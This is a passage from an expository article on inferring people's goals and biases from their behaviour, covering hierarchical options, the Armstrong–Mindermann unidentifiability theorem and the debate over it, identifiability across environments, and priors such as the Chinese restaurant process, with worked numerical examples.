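The likelihood of the walk is 0.757, and the probability that she used her skill is 0.554 / 0.757, or 0.73. A flat model gives the same walk a likelihood of 0.51, because in that model she has to get three separate choices right. If she had wandered into a dead end at the second corner, the skill would have added nothing to the sum, since it never produces that path.

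The observer uses the total as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so it doesn't have to decide which explanation is correct. If the skill could also start at the two later corners, the same three steps would have four explanations. With many skills, the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

### From a simulated taxi to real players

Cundy and Filan first tried the method on a simulated taxi driver in a 5-by-5 grid. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to a destination. The driver loses 1 point for each move and 10 for a failed attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger, and gains 20 for a successful delivery. Up to five squares have no penalty for entering, perhaps because they have little traffic, and the observer has to work out which ones.

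The driver also has two options, each leading to a square near a landmark. For instance, he might know the way to his workplace and reach the landmark next to it by driving to work first. These skills are useful, but the squares they lead to aren't always on the best route.

The paper puts the number of possible reward functions at about 6.7 million, but this counts each set of free squares once for every order in which the squares could be listed. Without the repeats there are 68,406, still far more than the handful of goals in a hand-written model.

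The observer saw up to five trips. As the trips accumulated, the model with options kept assigning high probability to the true reward function, while the flat model assigned it less and less. The flat model ignored the driver's habits, and as with any other ignored bias, more data made the inference worse.

In this test, the observer knew the driver's options. In another test, Cundy and Filan gave the observer only a list of 16 squares that the driver might know how to reach, and told it that the driver knew at most three. After five trips, with both methods using the correct value of β, the hierarchical method gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the flat method gave it less than 0.03.

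That wide gap is impressive, but it owes much to how short the list of possible skills was. Choosing at most three options from 16 destinations gives only 697 possible sets. Cundy and Filan had left out the nine squares in the middle of the grid, and they assumed that each option takes the best route to its destination. The driver was also a simulation that followed their model exactly. The test shows that leaving out someone's skills can ruin the inference, and that an observer can still infer the goal without knowing the skills if they come from a short list. It doesn't show whether real people's skills would fit on such a list.

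Their largest experiment uses real people playing the online game Wikispeedia, in which a player starts on one Wikipedia page and tries to reach another in as few clicks as possible. The researchers know the player's goal, which is the target page, so this is a more direct test than asking observers what they believe about a moving dot.

Cundy and Filan gave each click a reward of −1 and the target page a reward of 20. Their options were skills of the form "get to this page", for the pages that appeared most often in half of the recorded games. The top five were United States, Europe, United Kingdom, England and Earth. They left out games in which the player used the back button and the few games longer than 20 clicks.

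The best fit had about 150 options. The fitted β was 0.4 for choosing what to do next, while β for carrying out an option was fixed at 3. So players appear unreliable on most topics but good at reaching one or two hundred familiar pages. That seems plausible, although a page can also appear often just because many other pages link to it.

Each model then used the first few clicks of unseen games to predict which of two pages was the target. The wrong page was chosen at random from those the same number of clicks from the player's current page as the target. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The flat model averaged 62% and the hierarchical model 66%.

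The paper calls this a large boost, which seems generous for a fall in the error rate from 38% to 34%. The options had improved the prediction of players' clicks far more. On the games used for fitting, they halved the negative log likelihood, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the data. The two figures come from different games and aren't strictly comparable, but a much better account of how people play still led to only slightly better guesses about where they were going.

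An earlier method by Robert West and Jure Leskovec, which used hand-designed features, still did better than the hierarchical model. Its features drew heavily on the text of the pages, while the hierarchical model used only the links between them. Someone who has just clicked on "Violin" is probably not looking for a page about volcanoes, but a theory of planning can't supply that knowledge. Even without the text, the hierarchical model matched a simpler method based on how similar two pages' topics are.

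### Other models of the same detour

People may take a detour because they don't look very far ahead, rather than because they plan with skills. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, model a person who adds up rewards over a limited number of steps, which can change with the situation, and uses a rough estimate for everything beyond. They tested the model on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

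Kim and colleagues' gains are larger than the one Cundy and Filan found in Wikispeedia, but they are for predicting people's next actions rather than their goals. The new method also inferred a reward consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to come mainly from a better planner. A walker can miss a shortcut by not planning far ahead or by following a familiar route, and nobody has yet compared these two explanations on the same people.

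A person might also want different things at different times. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) infers a separate reward function for each of several hidden intentions. A small neural network estimates which intention is active at each step from what has happened so far. Using data from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 places, the model found three intentions, which the researchers named water, home and exploration. It also predicted the mice's moves better than earlier methods of this kind. From recordings of human-controlled robot arms, it recovered four phases, named approach, grasp, carry and idle.

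The researchers set the number of intentions in advance, and they could not directly verify a mouse's intentions, such as whether it was exploring. In a small simulated world where they knew the true intentions, the method recovered them well.

Within each intention, this model plans as if the intention would last forever. It can't represent someone as heading for the square because it is on her way to the station, only as wanting the square first and then the station. An earlier subgoal model by Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum also treats the parts as belonging to the task, whereas Cundy and Filan treat them as shortcuts that the planner adds.

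Sometimes there is no need to guess where one skill ends and the next begins. *SPLASH!* (2025), a method for learning rewards in long adversarial tasks, has people demonstrate by choosing from a menu of skills that the designers wrote beforehand, so the record contains the skills themselves. This suits a person directing a robot through an interface, but no such record exists for a woman walking to the station.

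### When the planning contains some of the values

All the inference methods so far assume that the observer can separate what a person wants from how she plans. Steiner's context agents are a reason to doubt that assumption.

The agent has simplified pictures of the world, called contexts, each with its own states and actions. It starts in a top-level context with some goal, works out a policy and takes the first action. If that action is physical, such as moving a muscle, the agent performs it, observes the result and starts again from the top. Otherwise, the action leads to another context and sets the goal there, as "go to the shop" does for someone planning to get groceries. The agent then has to work out a policy for getting to the shop, whereas an option would already include one.

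A plan can return to an earlier context, so contexts don't have to be ordered from general to specific. In Steiner's example, he is cycling to the shop when his bike light dies. He decides to buy batteries, which means going to the shop, so he is back in the same context with a different goal. Such loops are harmless as long as the agent always eventually acts in the real world.

The difficulty is that part of what a person values lies in how she moves from one context to the next. Someone who wants groceries could buy them or steal them from a neighbour. The goal "get groceries" allows both, but for most people it leads to thoughts of shops and never of the neighbour's kitchen. An AI system that took only the top-level goal and pursued it with a more powerful planner would lose this restriction.

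Steiner suggests that if an AI system learned people's contexts along with their goals, an instruction to do good might lead it to choose a cause, then to work on malaria, and then to consider ordinary ways of curing it. It would be less likely to search for a bizarre plan that technically counts as good. This protection depends on the quality of the contexts, which Steiner notes would have to contain a lot of information learned from humans. He describes context agents as impractical in their stated form and reports no experiments with them.

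The shopper's real reward function could include a large penalty for theft. Goals and planning can then be separated again, and a stronger planner would still go to the shop. This works if someone can write down the penalty, but inferring it from her shopping is much harder, because a shopper who considers stealing and rejects it behaves exactly like one who never thinks of it.

The Boltzmann rule treats every available option that a person passes over as evidence that she values it less than the one she chose. That inference happens to be right for the shopper who never thought of stealing, but it is wrong for the traveller who never thought of borrowing a bicycle, since she might have been delighted with the idea.

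## Can behaviour alone show which human model is right?

If a friend offered the traveller his bicycle, the observer would soon learn whether she minds cycling. But even unlimited data of this kind may not settle every such question. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered the extreme case in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thought it was still wide open.

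An AI system needs only the table to imitate someone. To do better than she does, it also has to decide which of her actions are mistakes. If she takes a long route, for example, the system should show her a shorter one if she is lost, but not if she chose the route for the view. Researchers usually choose between models by accuracy, which doesn't help here because every model that reproduces the table is equally accurate. Christiano accepted that simple models of error work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

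### One walk, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They define a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if

p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π completely and has to choose among the pairs of planner and reward function that produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner returns π whatever the reward function is. So unless the observer assumes something about the planner, behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

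At the junction, for example, at least four pairs explain why the woman turns left towards the station. An AI system meant to help her would act very differently depending on which pair it inferred.

| Her planner | Her reward function | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Reaching the station is good | Help her get to the station |
| Picks the worst action | Reaching the station is bad | Keep her away from the station |
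| Ignores rewards and always turns left | Nothing matters | Anything |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does anyway, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing what she does now |

The second row is the first with both signs reversed. A planner that picks the worst action under −R behaves exactly like one that picks the best action under R.

Regret is the difference between the best total reward available and the total that the system achieves. If a system can't rule out any reward function, its regret could be at least half of the worst possible, whatever it does. Suppose that policies can score anything from 0 to 100 under R, and the system's policy scores 70, so its regret is 30. If the person's real reward function is −R, the best possible score is 0 and the system gets −70, so its regret is 70. The two regrets always add up to 100, so one of them must be at least 50.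 This example is a simple case of an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here.

### Whether simplicity picks out the right pair

Nobody seriously believes that the woman hates the station and keeps going there by mistake. The natural response is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

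Their argument starts from the fact that running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function generates the policy. The shortest program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But adding a few symbols to a program for the policy, meaning "ignore the reward and do this" or "the reward is 1 for doing this", turns it into one of the strange pairs in the last two rows of the table. The strange pairs are therefore always among the simplest compatible pairs. Reversing both signs also takes only a few symbols, so the pair (−p, −R) is about as simple as the intended pair (p, R), which people would consider a sensible account of her biases and wants.

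The number of symbols meant by "a few" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the intended pair is written as the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Translating between languages adds at most a constant number of bits, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which these conversions add at most c bits, for some c that seems low. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

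The constant matters even in a reasonable language. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a pair that is 50 bits longer than another starts out about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The proof shows that the strange pairs rank close to the top, but not that they rank above the intended pair. To show that they do, Armstrong and Mindermann need the intended pair to be much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and give three reasons to believe it.

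Human biases are complicated, and an intended pair has to capture their details. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both within and between cultures, so choosing one answer takes information that the policy may not contain. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

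Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy itself.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that these three reasons are not enough, because the intended pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. In that case, the shortest program for the woman's behaviour works by applying her real planner to her real reward function. Each strange pair then contains the intended pair plus a few extra symbols, and Occam's razor picks the intended pair.

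He also thought that the argument would prove too much, because it would equally imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. A strange rival theory could have an empty universe at the start and a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. The true laws, like the true model of a human, are complicated and contain information that a list of events doesn't, and physicists haven't finished finding them either.

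Armstrong agreed that the conjecture had much weaker formal support than the rest. He wasn't very worried about the particular strange pairs in the paper, since two bits of information would rule them all out. But he expected other pairs, almost as strange, to take their place, and thought that a programmer who had excluded all of those would already have written the intended pair by hand.

Armstrong's main defence of the conjecture was about biases. An intended pair implies how far the person falls short of her best choice in almost every situation. The strange pairs imply only that she never falls short, or always does so by the same amount. He compared the two to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a policy and a complicated list of biases should be larger than one that unpacks into the policy alone, unless there is a simple way to work out the biases from the policy. Kokotajlo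 answered that this assumed what was in dispute, because his hypothesis implies that there is such a way. Armstrong conceded that there might be, but took the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

So they disagree about the conjecture, not the theorem. Kokotajlo is right that nobody has proved the conjecture, but his alternative is also unproven, and he doubted it himself. He suspected that the simplest account of a brain would have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts an AI system should respect and which it should improve on. Armstrong has a similar view of the division. His *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* describes seeing something as having preferences, which it may pursue irrationally, as a stance the observer takes.

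The problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo objected that a pointless double negative can be added to any theory, and that Occam's razor deals with these because they make the theory longer. That works when one version is longer. But "pick the highest number" and "pick the lowest number" are equally short instructions, so choosing between them is more like choosing which electric charge to call positive. Physicists could swap those labels and the theory would be just as simple and make the same predictions.

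Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour aren't interchangeable, because a system that maximizes one may do the opposite of a system that maximizes the other. In physics, by contrast, theories that make the same predictions can be used interchangeably. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory to calculate an orbit.

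### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation can't supply. For example, assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that the woman hates the station. The restaurant experiments also relied on such assumptions. Evans and colleagues could infer tastes and biases together because their list of planners included naive and sophisticated ones but none that aimed for the worst outcome.

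Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. An AI system may not be able to learn those assumptions just by watching people, which limits what Zhi-Xuan can show by appealing to human ability.

Looking inside the person's head would be of limited help. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is so strong that she will almost certainly win, but Bob is betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. She calls, either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and believes he has the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer who knew what each variable stood for could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or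 from Bob's behaviour. But the parts of a brain have no labels. In a talk, Armstrong showed a diagram of an agent with the labels erased and pointed out that "knowledge" and "preferences" could swap places.

He hopes that not all the assumptions need to be written by hand. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he suggests that if an AI system already understands human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, he said no, but expected it to come much closer than other approaches. However, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that a system that knows people's irrationalities can exploit them.

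### The bad driver in several tasks

A suggestion in the thread under Steiner's post is that varied recordings of a man driving badly in a racing game could reveal his wish to win. This is a good test of how much can be inferred from such data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent driver who wants to win takes 95% of corners cleanly and accelerates fully on 90% of straights. For a competent driver who doesn't care about winning, the figures are 60% and 50%. In a race with ten corners and ten straights, the man takes six corners cleanly and accelerates fully on nine straights. If he is competent, his cornering is 260 times as likely if he doesn't care as if he wants to win, while his driving on the straights is about 40 times as likely if he wants to win. An observer who assumes he is competent will conclude that he probably doesn't care, at odds of about 6.5 to 1.

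The observer then watches him in the game's other modes, where he delivers parcels, follows another car or explores. He takes about 60% of corners cleanly in each mode. If the observer treats this as his level of skill, the corners in the race no longer count against his wanting to win. That leaves only the straights as evidence, and they favour his wanting to win by 40 to 1. The suggestion works without data from outside the game.

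But the observer has assumed that a habit that shows up under every goal is a lack of skill. The man might instead be an excellent driver who enjoys running wide at corners. Seeing the habit across varied tasks is evidence against a separate odd desire in each mode, because four desires take longer to describe than one lack of skill. But a single odd desire shared by every mode takes about as long to describe as a single lack of skill, and it predicts the same driving. Observing more modes won't separate these two explanations if he drives the same way in all of them.

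An obvious test is to offer him a steering aid. If he switches it on, he presumably didn't want to run wide. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) considers a similar test for someone bidding for chocolate. Just before she bids, an announcer mentions a random number, and her bid moves towards it. This could be a bias, or she could enjoy naming numbers close to ones she has just heard. To find out, the observer lets her choose the announcer's number. If she enjoys matching it, she should choose a low number so that she can match it cheaply. If she is biased and knows it, she should choose the price she was already going to bid, which cancels the bias.

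If she chooses her own price, the observer can still call her perfectly rational by adding another desire, to name numbers close to her true valuation. Armstrong argues that this explanation seems contrived only because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want money and know roughly how to keep it. He doesn't dispute these assumptions, but says a system won't get them from observation, so someone has to put them in.

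The same goes for tasks with known goals, which *Supervised Reward Inference* uses to learn how behaviour relates to reward. If someone pays the man for every clean corner and he still runs wide at 40% of them, he probably can't steer. This assumes that he wants the money and that he steers equally well when nobody is paying him. Most people would accept both assumptions in a driving game. They would find it harder to agree on assumptions about career choices, where it is much less clear what counts as a mistake.

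### What several environments can identify

Theorems about observing people in varied environments are more encouraging, but they assume that the observer knows at least something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person behaves in every situation, so further environments would add no information.

Even with a known planner, behaviour in a single environment leaves the reward function partly ambiguous. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows how her actions change the world and how she discounts the future, her behaviour determines her reward function only up to what *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls a state-dependent potential. The potential works like a payment for entering a place that she has to give back, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. The earlier payments of 80 for entering the park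 and −100 for leaving it are an example, since they cancel out at a discount factor of 0.8.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. With β = 1, the rewards at the junction are −0.13 for turning left and −2.13 for turning right, and a Boltzmann planner with these rewards turns left 88% of the time, as she does. But if the station moved to the other end of the street, the planner would still turn left 88% of the time.

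A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the way home from the park is closed one day, so that anyone who enters the park has to stay there. Under the original reward function, going straight home is worth 6 and going to the park is worth 0. With the extra rewards, going to the park is worth 80, so the two reward functions now predict opposite choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choices. The environments must differ in such a way that no set of extra rewards like those for the park leaves her choices unchanged in both.

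Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), show that if the observer can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the size of the problem and ε is the error the observer will accept. But a badly chosen environment may be useless however long the observer watches. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what an environment can reveal depends on how the available routes differ. If every route to the station is equally shady, for example, no amount of feedback about routes will show whether the woman likes shade. The paper's tests on 200 random layouts confirm that the remaining ambiguity depends on the layout.

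Sometimes the behaviour to be explained is a person's feedback on an AI system, and the person may be wrong about what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) works out how much ambiguity about the person's values remains if the observer has a model of the person's beliefs about the system's behaviour, and under what conditions none remains. It also offers a looser requirement for cases where the observer can't model those beliefs exactly.

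Another way to avoid an exact model is to assume only a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this with several people who share a reward function. The observer sets a limit on how far from optimal each person might be, then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone's behaviour falls within their limit.

Suppose two neighbours with the same tastes walk to the station. The route through the square is two blocks longer than the side streets, and both would walk up to v extra blocks for the pleasure of passing through the square. Assume that, counting this pleasure, each neighbour's route is at most one block worse than the best option. One neighbour goes through the square, so v must be at least 1. The other takes the side streets, so v is at most 3.

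If the first neighbour doesn't care about the square and goes that way out of habit, v is 0, a value the observer has ruled out. A limit of two blocks would allow v to be 0, but it would also allow any other value up to 4. The two walks are the same in either case, so the observer can't tell from them which limit to use.

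## What prior or loss should rank the candidate models?

A large hypothesis space usually contains many human models that explain the same walk, so the observer needs a way to rank them. Steiner suggested a loss function or a prior probability, and the two are closely related. A loss function gives each model a penalty, and the observer picks the model with the smallest one. If we take the logarithm of Bayes' rule and change the sign, the most probable model is the one with the smallest value of

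loss = −log P(actions | model) − log P(model)

The left term penalizes a model for predicting the person's actions badly, and the right term, the prior, penalizes it for being implausible before anyone has seen her act. The prior can be based on the model's length, a rule for adding new parts, or what other people want.

### Three ways to be wrong

An inference can be wrong about what a person will do or about what she wants, and it can do harm when an AI system acts on it. The sizes of these errors can differ greatly. Suppose a woman walks to the station through the square on four mornings out of five, purely out of habit, although the side streets are two blocks shorter. In the observer's model, she chooses between the two routes by the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1.39, and likes the square enough to walk three extra blocks for it. The model gives the square a probability of 0.8, which matches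 how often she takes it, but it is wrong about her reward by three blocks because she doesn't care about the square.

The harm from this mistake depends on what the system does next. If it plans her walk to the station, it sends her two blocks out of her way. If the square is closed, it sends her down the side streets and the mistake does no harm. If her route had five such squares, the same mistake would add ten blocks.

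Only prediction error is easy to measure. The observer can set aside some of her walks, fit the model to the rest, and check what probability it gave to the walks it hadn't seen. To measure reward error, he would need her true reward function, which is what he is trying to infer. Researchers have it only in special cases, such as simulated people or games like Wikispeedia. To measure harm, he would also need to know where the system will act. In some environments, a small difference between two reward functions leads to a large loss, so nobody can guarantee good performance without knowing something about the environment. Hong and colleagues avoided measuring performance for this reason.

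Comparing two reward functions is difficult even when both are known. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) repeats the objection that two functions with similar values can rank policies in opposite orders, and it criticizes other obvious measures too. Checking the inferred rewards on a sample of situations covers only that sample, and a system that maximizes reward will seek out situations beyond it. Training a system on the inferred reward function and scoring it by the true one takes a lot of compute, and a bad score may result from the training rather than the inferred function.

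Skalse and colleagues' own measure first removes differences that can't affect how policies rank, such as a reward for entering the park that she loses on leaving. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and takes the distance between them. They prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees small regret and a large distance means that large regret is possible. Because the measure needs the true reward function, it helps researchers who test a method on simulated people but not an observer across the road.

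In practice, the observer ranks models by how well they predict and uses the prior to choose between models that predict about equally well.

### Counting bits

One reason to infer a reward function is that it can summarise behaviour briefly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's early argument that a reward function often describes behaviour much more parsimoniously than a policy does. For example, "She wants to reach the station" is shorter than a list of what she does at every corner.

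Candidate models can be ranked by description length, which is the number of bits needed to encode the model plus the number needed to encode the data given the model. An action to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the data take fewer bits when the model predicts them better. For example, an action with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 takes 2.

Suppose a flat model of the woman takes 20 bits to state and then encodes her decisions in 1.2 bits each on average. A hierarchical model takes 60 bits to state, because it also lists her skills, but it encodes her decisions in 0.7 bits each.

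| Decisions observed | Flat model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 + 60 = 80 bits | 60 + 35 = 95 bits |
| 80 | 20 + 96 = 116 bits | 60 + 56 = 116 bits |
| 100 | 20 + 120 = 140 bits | 60 + 70 = 130 bits |

The skills add 40 bits to the hierarchical model and save half a bit per decision, so the two models' totals are equal after 80 decisions. If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, comparing these totals amounts to applying Bayes' rule. After 50 decisions, the flat model's total is 15 bits smaller, so the odds are about 33,000 to 1 in its favour. After 100 decisions, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the hierarchical model.

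If she plans with skills, the observer therefore prefers the wrong model for 80 decisions, mostly with great confidence, and explains her habits as desires. Preferring short descriptions is a sensible default, but it makes him slow to accept a complicated truth, and it can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite however long he watches.

In the example, a bit of model counts for as much as a bit of data. Some researchers choose the relative weight themselves. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that explains what it observes with short programs. The system multiplies the error of a program with k steps by λᵏ, where λ is above 1 and a larger λ favors short programs more strongly. An extra step is worth adding if it cuts the error by more than about 9% when λ = 1.1, or by more than a third when λ = 1.5.

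Some evidence suggests that people prefer plans that are short to describe. Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018), in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, tested whether people solving a new kind of problem look for the solution with the fewest actions or the one that is simplest to describe, and found that simplicity of description mattered more. If this holds more widely, a prior that favours short hierarchical plans is partly a claim about how people think, which experiments can check. A prior that favours short reward functions seems harder to defend this way, since nobody has shown that people want simple things.

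### Leaving room for new subgoals

Any fixed list of subgoals will be too short for somebody. A non-parametric prior leaves the list open. The best-known example is the Chinese restaurant process, which gets its name from an imaginary restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Each new customer tends to join a table that already has many people, but sometimes starts a new one. If the customers are walks and the tables are subgoals, the probabilities for walk number N are

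P(existing subgoal k) = n_k / (N − 1 + α)

P(new subgoal) = α / (N − 1 + α)

Here n_k is the number of earlier walks with subgoal k, and α sets how readily new subgoals appear. Suppose α is 1, and the woman has gone by the square on six walks and by the bakery on three. For the tenth walk, the prior probability is 0.6 for the square, 0.3 for the bakery and 0.1 for somewhere new. After 99 walks, the probability of somewhere new would be only 0.01. The list of subgoals can keep growing, but it grows more and more slowly.

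Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, built this prior into a model of people with subgoals. Their setting is a warehouse with three delivery points and nine items in three rows. A worker gets a list of one to three items, at most one from each row, and must collect them on the way to a delivery point. Workers can also pick up other items if this adds no steps, so the items on a worker's path aren't necessarily on the list.

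The model cuts each path at the points where the worker reaches an item on the list. Between cuts, the worker is a Boltzmann planner heading for the next item, and the likelihood of the path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. If the path misses an item on the list, its likelihood is 0. Each step has a penalty of 2 and β is 6. A sideways step that makes the path two steps longer is therefore about 26 billion times less likely than a direct one, so a detour is almost conclusive evidence of a subgoal.

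Many paths contain no detour, and then the evidence comes from repetition. If a quarter of the shortest paths happen to pass item 3, four workers in a row will all pass it by chance only once in 256 times. To use this evidence, the model has to consider several paths together. It applies the Chinese restaurant process to whole lists, so that paths at the same table share a list, and combines the prior with the likelihood:

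existing list k: n_k / (N − 1 + α) × P(path | list k)

new list: α / (N − 1 + α) × average of P(path | list) over all possible lists

Nakahashi and colleagues set α to 0.015. With eight paths, the prior probability that a given path needs its own list is then about 0.2%, so the prior strongly favors reusing a list.

They estimated the posterior by Gibbs sampling, which changes one part of an explanation at a time. Every path starts at its own table. The algorithm reseats each path in turn at random, with probabilities proportional to the two quantities above. It then draws a new list for each table given the paths now seated there. They ran 5,000 rounds and allowed 1,000 for the process to settle. They estimated each list's probability as the share of rounds in which it appeared.

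In the experiment, 29 adults looked at eight paths for each of 22 jobs and said how many lists the job had and which items were on them. The table shows how well the model and three alternative models matched the share of people who chose each list.

| Model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant process | 0.973 |
| Same planner, but each path on its own | 0.644 |
| Longest list that fits each path | 0.495 |
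| Share of paths that contain the list | 0.267 |

The comparison between the top two rows matters most because those models differ only in the prior. In one job, every path included item 5 along with various other items. People and the full model inferred that the list was just item 5, while the other models inferred more lists than necessary. In another job, no path contained a detour, but people and the full model still inferred both true lists, item 1 and item 3.

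The correlation of 0.973 is very high, probably partly because some lists were obviously wrong. The warehouse allows only 63 different lists, so the participants, like those in the maze experiments, were choosing from a predefined space. The prior fixed what a list could contain, though not how many lists were in use.

Nakahashi and colleagues also measured the benefit of acting on the inferred lists. A simulated helper studied some earlier paths, watched a new worker set off, and went to fetch an item it expected the worker to need. The worker scored 100 points for finishing and lost 2 for each action. After studying only a few paths, the helper with the full model did almost as well as one that knew the true lists, while the rival models' results varied much more. The workers in this test always took the best route for their list, so the helper never had to account for mistakes.

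The authors acknowledge a weakness in their prior. It makes a list more likely because workers have used it before, whereas a real person would also consider how efficient the list is.

### What newer open-ended priors recover

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses the same process to sort people by what they want. Its simulated walkers moved on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects, and some were drawn to red objects and others to blue. Given 20 paths, the method found both types after 500 rounds and put every path in the right group. After 300 rounds, it still had three groups, or four at higher values of α.

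The method sorted the paths much less well with three types. It scored 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first grid had no blue objects, so a walker who loved blue could only avoid red and looked much like one who loved black. The abstract reports that the method found the right number of types in every run, but the discussion reports that it could not keep the three groups apart on the second grid.

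The method sorted people perfectly by type, but it was clearly much worse at inferring what they wanted. With two types, the average distance between the true and inferred reward weights was 1.355, where 0 is a perfect match and two unrelated sets of weights would be about 1.41 apart. A method that fitted one reward function to everybody scored 1.194. The authors warn that these two figures measure different things, and Skalse and colleagues criticize this kind of distance.

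The Chinese restaurant process also has a richer relative, the Pitman–Yor process, which makes something new more likely when there has already been a lot of variety. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) uses a version with two levels to model how people learn sequences from reusable pieces. With n pieces used so far, K of them different, the prior probability of going beyond the pieces already used in this sequence is

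(α + dK) / (α + n)

where d is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 1, d at 0.5 and four different pieces among ten, this gives 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the Chinese restaurant process. The new piece comes from a library shared by all the sequences, so it is often one that the learner has used elsewhere. The same arrangement would suit subgoals, since a place that is new to one person's walks is often familiar from other people's.

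### Writing goals as programs

With all these priors, someone still has to specify what a goal can be. In the warehouse, a goal is a list of items, and on the grid it is a set of weights on colours. People's goals are more varied. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man whose goal was to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They represent a goal as a small program that reads a record of what someone did and returns a score. A program might, for example, give a point each time a ball leaves the player's hand and comes to rest in the bin.

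To study what goals people invent, researchers put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to make up a one-player game with a scoring system. The researchers then translated the 98 usable games by hand into a purpose-built programming language. Participants relied heavily on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls.

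The games also reused structures heavily, with the five most common making up 47.5% of all occurrences in the programs. But 63 of the 126 different structures appeared only once, and these made up about 12% of occurrences. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard rule of thumb in statistics, takes that share as the chance that the next occurrence will be a new structure. By that rule, about one in eight structures in the next game would be new, so a prior that allowed only the structures already seen would often exclude one that the game uses.

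Davidson and colleagues then learned a score for how human a program looks. They described each game by 89 features, such as its size, whether any part is redundant and how well its parts fit together. They made damaged copies of real games by replacing random parts, and weighted the features so that the real games scored higher than the copies. A search procedure maintained a varied collection of games, altered them at random, and kept a change if it improved the score or produced a new type of game.

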